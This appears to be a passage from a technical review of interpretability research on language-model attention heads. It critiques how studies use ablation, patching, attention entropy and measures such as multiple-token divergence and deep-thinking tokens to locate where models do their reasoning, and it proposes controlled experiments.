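| Square of a sum | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Square of a sum | 1 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| Square of a sum | 2 | 6 | 13 | 16 |

The lowest entropy coincides with the patching peak in one of six rows, and never with the ablation peak. On the second task, Gupta and colleagues point to Head 2's fairly low entropy of 0.31 at layer 13, where patching had its largest effect. But that effect was to move the prediction further from the correct run.

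They also conclude that a head must attend selectively to matter, though selectivity alone isn't enough. Head 1 is a counterexample. Its entropy never fell below 0.61 in the layers they report, yet ablating it at layer 17 changed predictions on the second task by 0.035 standard deviations, about half the largest effect of any head.

Each row of the table also combines unrelated heads, since head numbers don't correspond across layers. The comparison of Heads 0 and 2 within layer 0 is the most useful result because it avoids this problem. But it comes from a model with three heads per layer, and Gupta and colleagues accept that two synthetic tasks can't establish a general pattern.

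### Why patching and ablation can peak at different layers

Ablation removes a head's output from a normal run, while patching restores it in a corrupted one, so a head can have a large effect in one test and a small effect in the other.

Suppose a head in layer 0 adds 10 to the prediction in both the normal and the corrupted run, because it carries information that the corruption doesn't affect. Ablating it lowers the prediction by 10, but patching its normal output into the corrupted run changes nothing. Now suppose a head in layer 6 adds 3 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted one, and a later head supplies the missing 3 if the layer 6 head is ablated. Patching the layer 6 head restores 3, but ablating it doesn't change the prediction. Something like this could explain the different peaks in TabPFN, although Gupta and colleagues didn't test it.

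Patching results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. On the second task, Gupta and colleagues first replaced 25 of the 50 numbers with random ones. This raised some predictions and lowered others, so the average changed by only about 0.05. They calculated recovery as a percentage of that gap, so a shift of 0.01 would count as 20 per cent recovery. The apparent peaks in recovery changed with the random seed, so they relied instead on a corruption that added 3 to each of ten numbers and changed the average prediction by 1.81.

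Patching too much at once isn't informative either. The later layers' only input is the residual stream, so copying all of it guarantees full recovery wherever the computation takes place. Gupta and colleagues did this at each layer and recovered about 100 per cent of the prediction every time. They attribute this to a highly distributed representation, but the result would be the same without one.

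### Heads that attend to the first token

A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token has a concentration score close to the maximum. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored each head by its average attention to the first token, then ablated heads one at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing a high-scoring head left accuracy on MMLU close to normal, while removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and occasionally lowered accuracy. The early layers of the Llama model were an exception, because scores there were high but removing some heads lowered accuracy.

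A high concentration score can mark an idle head, which is the opposite of what you would expect if you took sharp attention as a sign of work. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that low entropy and attention to the first token often pick out different heads, so a high score doesn't always mean that a head is idle.

Heads that seem idle individually can also matter as a group. Sok and colleagues pruned many heads at once, starting with those that scored highest. At a pruning ratio of 12.5 per cent, Gemma's average accuracy over eight tests fell only from 64.8 to 64.1 per cent. At 25 per cent, the Llama model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.3 to 52.4 per cent, and its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

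### Choosing heads by what they write

Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is who has been to Paris. A head could attend to "Eiffel Tower" and push the model towards answering "Yuki", a word the head didn't attend to. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) designed a score to find such heads.

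The method scores a head by multiplying its attention weight at each position by how much the vector it would add from there raises the correct answer's score. It sums these products over the relevant passage, then subtracts the total for the rest of the text, scaled to the passage's length. In the paper's example, one head gives a relevant position 0.30 of its attention but adds almost nothing to the answer's score, while another gives it only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

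To test their selection, Gema and colleagues replaced the chosen heads' queries with fixed averages, so that the heads could no longer choose where to attend according to the current token. They measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones using ROUGE-L, which is based on shared word sequences:

| How they chose 50 heads in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
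| Attention to a token that matches the answer | 0.292 |
| Attention to the relevant passage, minus the rest | 0.148 |
| Contribution to the answer from the passage, minus the rest | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402.

Choosing heads by what they write (their contribution) worked best here, but half of the improvement over the older method came from better measurement of where heads attend. The older method was badly suited to these questions because it looks for literal copying. Across six models, choosing heads by contribution worked clearly better than choosing them by attention to the passage on three and about the same on two. Attention worked better on the sixth, Gemma 3 27B, where ablating 20 heads chosen by attention lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by contribution.

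The method also risks being circular, because it picks heads that raise the correct answer's score and then shows that removing them makes the answer worse. Gema and colleagues address this by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which did little damage. They describe those heads as raising the answer's score from elsewhere in the text. But a head can also have a negative score because it makes the correct answer less likely, and removing such a head shouldn't hurt performance.

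Tests on other tasks are more convincing. Ablating the same 50 heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, while its arithmetic and its recall of facts learned in training stayed near normal. Elsewhere, ablating this selection of heads did more damage than ablating the other selections in only 6 of 12 combinations of model and long-text benchmark.

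None of these experiments isolates the effect of disagreement between heads. Gema and colleagues expect the fixed queries to make attention roughly even. If they do, the ablated heads' attention patterns become both more spread out and more alike, and either change could cause the damage. But a fixed query can still give more weight to certain keys, such as the attention sink's, so the attention may not be even.

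*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt. Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task. The two groups overlap little, and the paper's ablations show that function-vector heads drive this kind of learning. Attention is still relevant, though, because function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores.

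### Steadfast and wavering heads

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, also used an entropy score, but calculated it from each head's output instead of its attention. While a model reasoned about a multiple-choice question, they measured how strongly each head's output at every token favoured each answer option. They converted these strengths into probabilities and took their entropy. They called a head "steadfast" if its entropy stayed low and "wavering" if it stayed high.

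The entropy of a head's output over the options can be high even when its attention entropy is low. A head with all its attention on one word can still give four options equal weight in its output, which produces the maximum entropy of 1.39 nats. A head with almost no output also gets close to this maximum, so high entropy over the options may mean that the head contributes little to the choice.

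Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions to choose 30 heads of each type, then fine-tuned only those heads, less than 1 per cent of the model's weights. Averaged over three sets of questions, the accuracies were:

| Weights trained | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 67.8 |
| All | 51.8 | 72.5 |
| 30 wavering heads | 51.5 | 75.4 |
| 30 steadfast heads | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| 30 random heads | 48.3 | 74.6 |

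Training the wavering heads reportedly recovers over 98 per cent of the performance of full training, but that figure includes the accuracy the model had before training. On the Llama model's best-performing question set, full training raised accuracy from 54.2 to 70.9 per cent. Training the wavering heads raised it to 69.6 per cent, which is 92 per cent of the gain, and training random heads achieved 73 per cent of the gain.

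The advantage over random heads looks real for Llama, where Zhang and colleagues repeated the random selection three times and the wavering heads did better than the random heads each time. For Qwen, the average advantage is only 0.8 points, and they don't report how much the results vary between random selections.

The proposed explanation for the result is the size of the training signal. If a head already supports the right answer with confidence, training has little left to correct. This explains where a model can learn, but it is weak evidence about where the model does its work, because a head that does its job perfectly might gain nothing from training even though removing it could severely harm performance.

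### What ablation and patching can miss

Removing heads one at a time can miss work that several heads share or that backup heads take over. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copied head outputs from runs where a small Qwen model reasoned step by step into runs where it answered directly. Copying one head's output had no meaningful effect, but copying several together moved the model towards its step-by-step behaviour.

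They then ablated the selected heads while the model reasoned. Accuracy fell from 65.6 per cent to zero, though the test had only 32 problems. Ablating random heads lowered it to 37.5 per cent. Ablating heads chosen by their response to random activations lowered it further, to 12.5 or 28.1 per cent depending on the measure used to choose them. Some of the effect may therefore come from heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

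Gema and colleagues found a similar gap between single heads and groups. In two models, they also ranked heads by patching them individually. Of the top ten heads in that ranking, only two in one model and three in the other were in the top ten by contribution. One of their explanations is that parallel paths compensate when a single head changes.

The choice of outcome measure can also hide an effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a copying task that the model solved 99.5 per cent of the time. Ablating each of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 nats on average. That would reduce a probability of 0.90 to 0.60, and the answer would still count as correct.

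*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) studies a transformer trained on gene activity and ranks its heads by how well their attention matches known gene regulation. Making the attention of the top ten heads uniform left the AUROC for predicting the effects of disrupting genes essentially unchanged at 0.703. The paper suggests that the relevant computation is in the values and MLPs. But zeroing the MLPs in three late layers had no effect either, so perhaps this AUROC is just hard to change.

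Removing a head can improve a measured outcome even as it makes the model worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase learning from context. It attributes this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that context can help predict.

Coding mistakes can also change the result completely. Huang found an existing program that was meant to ablate a single head but zeroed a slice of the attention block's output. The output projection has already mixed the heads together by that stage, so the program removed part of every head's contribution. Its results were almost uncorrelated with those of the correct method (correlation 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. Huang also recommends choosing heads on one set of examples, testing them on another, and comparing them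 with random heads from the same layers.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared the effects of disturbing attention at tokens with high cross-head divergence and at tokens with low divergence. AFIP changed attention to images but did not compare these two groups of tokens. Token reweighting changed the training. Sentence masking blocked attention to a sentence but did not disturb the heads at that sentence's own tokens.

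In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this. They studied long reasoning problems and found heads that push the model towards a wrong token. Removing one such head at the point of the error often restored the right answer. Their method intervenes when output entropy passes a threshold and uses a small trained network to choose the head. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over seven tasks by 6.8 points. When the method was given the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose from 41.7 to 61.3 per cent. Knowing which token to intervene at clearly helps, but they didn't try attention divergence as the signal for when to intervene.

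To test the localising claim, a researcher could calculate cross-head divergence in one layer for every token in a large set of texts. They could then pair each high-divergence token with a low-divergence token that has nearly the same number of visible positions and similar output entropy. For instance, both tokens might have about 500 visible positions and an output entropy of 0.8 nats, while one has a divergence of 0.6 and the other 0.1. Matching the heads' average entropy and their attention to sinks would also help.

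Giving every head the layer's mean attention distribution would reduce the divergence to zero, but it would also make high-divergence tokens seem more important simply because it changes them more. Where the heads already agree, the intervention changes nothing, so its effect is zero even if the heads are essential.

Disturbances of equal size avoid this. The researcher could take each head's attention weights from the same position in an unrelated text and blend them with its original weights. A head's output is a weighted sum, so moving the weights halfway to the replacement changes the output half as much as replacing them fully. The researcher can adjust the blend until the attention block's output moves the same distance at both tokens.

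The test should measure how much the model's probabilities change, for the next token and for perhaps the next 50, with the wording held fixed. Changes in either direction should count, since removing a head can also correct an error. If the high-divergence token had the larger effect in about half of the pairs, the score would be useless for finding where the model does its work. A clear majority on new texts would support the claim that the score can locate this work, especially if the result was similar with a different kind of disturbance and with later attention patterns frozen to limit compensation.

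The causal claim would need another comparison, because later layers receive only what the heads add to the residual stream, not the divergence between them. In a layer with two heads, giving both heads the average of their attention distributions removes the divergence, while swapping their distributions leaves it unchanged. Yet the swap moves the layer's output twice as far as averaging does, in the same direction. If the swap also did more damage, the size of the change to the output would explain the damage better than the loss of divergence.

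## Do other measures of internal effort mark the same tokens?

Some measures of a model's effort don't use attention, and most of these track how its next-token prediction forms. If cross-head divergence is high where the model works hardest, it should tend to be high at the same tokens as these measures. Checking this would be much easier than running interventions, but no published study seems to have done it. The other measures also have problems, which limit how much a match would prove.

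### Predictions from a shallow head

Some language models have a small extra prediction head, often a single transformer block, that speeds up text generation. *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) uses this head to estimate how much a prediction depends on the rest of the model. The head receives the full model's final vector for the previous token and the initial vector for the current token, but none of the full model's processing of the current token. The paper's measure, MTD, is the KL divergence of the full model's next-token prediction from the extra head's.

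Suppose the full model gives "19" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1. If the extra head gives them 0.85 and 0.15, MTD is about 0.01 nats, so one block was enough to get nearly the same prediction. If the extra head gives them 0.2 and 0.8, MTD is 1.15 nats. The full model then made a prediction that one block could not, which suggests that the model needed its depth at this token.

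This only works if the extra head has access to the current token. Consider the case of a model trained on two kinds of sequence, one of random tokens and one that repeats a single token. The current token can reveal which kind the model is processing, and the model's prediction then jumps from an even spread over the vocabulary to near certainty. With 50,000 possible tokens, an extra head without access to the current token could differ from the full model by 15.6 bits, although telling the two kinds apart takes almost no work.

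#### Tasks of known difficulty

Herrmann and colleagues trained small models on five tasks. Only one needed real computation, because the model had to infer the rules of an unfamiliar artificial language as it read each sequence. MTD was high on this task and low on memorised sequences, familiar languages, random tokens and copying. Ordinary prediction loss can't be used to make this distinction. In *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025), which introduced a forerunner of MTD, loss was highest on random tokens, which have no pattern to infer.

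Among the unfamiliar languages, MTD rose with complexity, with a correlation of 0.524 after controlling for prediction loss. The relationship was much weaker on real mathematics problems. In MiMo-7B, a solution's average MTD had a correlation of 0.179 with the problem's difficulty, so difficulty accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation. Prediction loss fell slightly as difficulty rose, so MTD at least measures something other than how surprising the text is.

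Correct solutions had lower MTD than incorrect ones. When a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem were compared, the one with lower MTD was correct 67 per cent of the time, and the one with lower prediction loss was correct 73 per cent of the time. But on MTD's predecessor, tested with a Llama model, correct answers had higher scores than incorrect ones. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some models tend to overcomplicate their reasoning and others to oversimplify it.

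#### Steering towards high divergence

The same two predictions can also be used to steer what a model writes, by favouring tokens that are likely under the full model's prediction but not under the extra head's. On toy tasks, this helped models construct valid shapes, while steering the other way helped them discover new combinations. In creative writing, an AI judge gave the best overall score to text written with a slight push towards high-MTD tokens. Reasoning did not clearly improve in preliminary experiments.

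Steering changes which words the model writes, but every token still passes through the same layers. A gain in reasoning would therefore have shown that high-MTD tokens are useful to write, not that they take more internal effort to produce.

#### What MTD can miss

MTD depends on how powerful the small extra head is. The gap disappears if the head is too powerful, and Herrmann and colleagues say that MTD adds little information beyond prediction loss if it is too weak. A large gap can also come from a simple pattern that the head never learned.

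MTD can also be low where the model is doing work. Suppose a model is writing "the answer is 19" and works out the number while predicting "is". The word "is" is easy to predict, so MTD is low there. If the extra head can then read "19" from the previous token's vector, MTD is low at the number as well.

### Predictions that settle late

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure how many layers a model's prediction takes to settle. They convert the residual stream after each layer into next-token probabilities, using the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end (a technique called the logit lens). They then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one. They count a token as settled at the first layer where this divergence is 0.5 or less, and call it a deep-thinking token if that layer is in roughly the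 last 15 per cent (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model).

In one plotted answer, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while numbers after an equals sign settled in later ones. This fits the idea that harder tokens need more layers.

Chen and colleagues mostly use the deep-thinking ratio, the share of an answer's tokens that are deep. Over 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark, its average correlation with accuracy was 0.687, compared with 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence. These correlations overstate the relationship for single answers, because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by ratio and compared the groups' average accuracies. If those accuracies were 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 per cent, the correlation could be close to 1 even though the ratio would be almost useless for predicting whether a single answer was correct.

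The ratio also doesn't measure the total amount of deep processing. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 per cent, while an incorrect one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 per cent. The incorrect answer therefore had about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710. Similarly, when they raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level, it became more accurate but its ratio fell.

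The ratio's success may not depend on the difficult steps, either. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and took a vote among the half with the highest ratios. Accuracy was 94.0 per cent when they calculated the ratio from the whole answer and 94.7 per cent when they used only the first 50 tokens, by which point a model has barely started on the problem.

#### A result that changes sign

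Replacing Jensen–Shannon divergence with KL divergence changed the correlation with accuracy on AIME 2025 from 0.869 to −0.698. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the instability of KL divergence, but they also kept the threshold at 0.5, which is much stricter for KL divergence. If the final layer gives a word a probability of 1, an earlier layer counts as settled under Jensen–Shannon divergence when it gives that word a probability of at least about 0.12, compared with 0.61 under KL divergence (using natural logarithms). The two versions may therefore label very different tokens as deep. A fair comparison would adjust the threshold so that both label the same share of tokens as deep.

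#### Other reasons for settling late

A prediction can also settle late because the model is only making small adjustments to its probabilities. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B. For most layers in the second half, skipping the layer barely affected the processing of later tokens but did affect the current prediction. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and doesn't produce results that the model can reuse. They also found that harder mathematics problems, and questions with more reasoning steps, did not shift the important processing to deeper layers.

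Rare words are another problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that they settled later than common words in all five Pythia models it tested, so an unusual surname could look like a difficult piece of reasoning. The difference remained with a tuned lens, which applies a small trained correction at each layer before reading out a prediction, so it wasn't just a fault of the logit lens. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) warns that when researchers compare collections of text, a different mix of token types can similarly look like a difference in depth.

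### Deep-thinking tokens and mutual-information peaks

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) identifies important tokens by estimating how strongly the model's vector at each token depends on the correct answer. The estimates peak suddenly at words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Preventing a model from writing these words hurt its reasoning, while suppressing other tokens had little effect. The measure assumes that a token is important if it is closely related to the answer. It doesn't measure effort, since a model can repeat a known answer without working anything out.

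Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, checked whether these peaks are also deep-thinking tokens in three reasoning models, using problems in mathematics, code, logic and common sense. Depending on the model and subject, between 63 and 94 per cent of the peaks were deep-thinking tokens. Yauw and colleagues take this as decisive evidence that the peaks lie within the deep-thinking tokens.

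Deep tokens made up 46 to 76 per cent of all tokens, so much of the overlap would be expected by chance. The 94 per cent overlap for a Qwen model on logic problems is clearly above chance, but the 63 per cent for a Llama model on code may not be.

Yauw and colleagues may have found so many deep tokens partly because they changed the definition. They count a prediction as settled only once it stays close to the final one through every later layer. Chen and colleagues count it as settled the first time it gets close, even if it then moves away, so the stricter rule can only add deep tokens.

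The two measures also pick out different words. The peaks were mostly words like "So", "Wait" and "First", while the most frequent deep tokens were spaces, punctuation and words such as "the". Commas and "the" are common everywhere, so their frequency among deep tokens need not conflict with Chen and colleagues' example, in which function words settle early. We would need to know what share of all commas is deep to tell whether commas settle unusually late.

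The peaks are unstable. When Yauw and colleagues ran each mathematics problem three times, on average only 9 to 28 per cent of the peak tokens appeared in all three runs. The peaks also depend on a setting that controls how close two vectors must be to count as similar. Raising it from 50 to 200 in the smaller Qwen model increased the share of common-sense problems with at least one peak from 4 to 88 per cent. At low settings, the peaks were mostly punctuation and spaces, so even the difference in vocabulary depends partly on this setting.

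### Divergence between reasoning steps

Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026), in *EvalQReason*, compare steps of a solution instead of layers. They average the model's next-token probabilities over all the tokens in a step, then measure how far this average diverges from the next step's. They expect coherent reasoning to change smoothly. In mathematics, correct solutions tended to have lower and steadier divergence than incorrect ones.

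Classifiers trained on these divergences predicted correct answers fairly well in mathematics but poorly in medicine:

| Problems | AUROC, simple classifiers | AUROC, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.76–0.82 | 0.82–0.90 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.58–0.63 | 0.62–0.68 |

Freja and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.97 on AIME problems, but Qwen2.5-7B solved only 33 of these. The published accuracy and F1 scores fit a test set of 24 problems with three correct solutions, so the 0.97 depends on where those three solutions ranked.

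Freja and colleagues conclude that models reason differently in medicine, but solution length could explain part of the contrast. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 60 per cent for short solutions and 31 per cent for long ones, so a classifier could do fairly well from the number of steps alone. On MedQA, the longest solutions were the most accurate, at 58 per cent, and the relationship between length and accuracy was weaker. They don't report a classifier trained only on length. The medical questions were also multiple-choice, which could contribute to the contrast.

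Averaging over a step creates another difficulty. If one step is in words and the next is mostly formulas, their averages will be far apart even if the reasoning is coherent. Because the method gives one value for each pair of steps, it also can't show which token in a step mattered.

### Comparing them with cross-head divergence

These measures don't agree on whether a high value goes with right or wrong answers:

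| Measure | What it assumes | High values went with |
|---|---|---|
| MTD | A prediction that one block can't match needed depth | Wrong answers in MiMo-7B |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Late settling means more work | Right answers in 30 of 32 settings |
| Divergence between steps | Good reasoning changes smoothly | Wrong answers in mathematics |

The models and problems differ, so this isn't a direct contradiction. But it does mean there is no established measure of effort to check cross-head divergence against.

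*SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucinations in image descriptions, comes closest to a joint test. For the same token and layer, it calculates how much selected heads overlap in where they attend in the image, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions from neighbouring layers. It adds these to a third score to choose which layers to rely on. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the first two scores, though calculating one would take little extra work, and its main illustrations of them use different tokens.

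The only other comparisons are with output entropy, which measures uncertainty rather than effort. Output entropy rose with cross-head divergence in Li, Liu and colleagues' study of image descriptions. But in Li, Wu and colleagues' study of mathematical reasoning, it fell slightly as the entropy of the averaged attention rose.

Attention scores and deep-thinking measures may mark different tokens, but the evidence is weak. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* found low concentration scores for punctuation and common function words, while many of Yauw and colleagues' deep-thinking tokens were of these types. However, the two studies used different models and texts, and concentration scores don't compare heads with one another.

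A direct test would take little work because MiMo-7B already has the extra head. A researcher could calculate cross-head divergence, MTD and settling depth at every token of the same texts. The comparison would have to allow for chance overlap and control for position, word frequency and output entropy, any of which could make unrelated scores rise together.

Agreement that remained after these controls would be informative, because attention weights and output predictions come from different parts of the model. Agreement between MTD and settling depth would be less informative, since both measures involve a comparison with the same final prediction.

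Disagreement between the measures would be harder to interpret. If the heads all agree at "The Colosseum is in" and the MLPs supply "Rome", cross-head divergence is zero, but MTD could be high and the prediction could settle late. At a comma, the heads might collect information from several places for use later in the sentence, while the next word is an easily predicted "and". Cross-head divergence would then be high, but MTD and settling depth would be low and would not detect this work, because they only measure how the model arrives at the next token.
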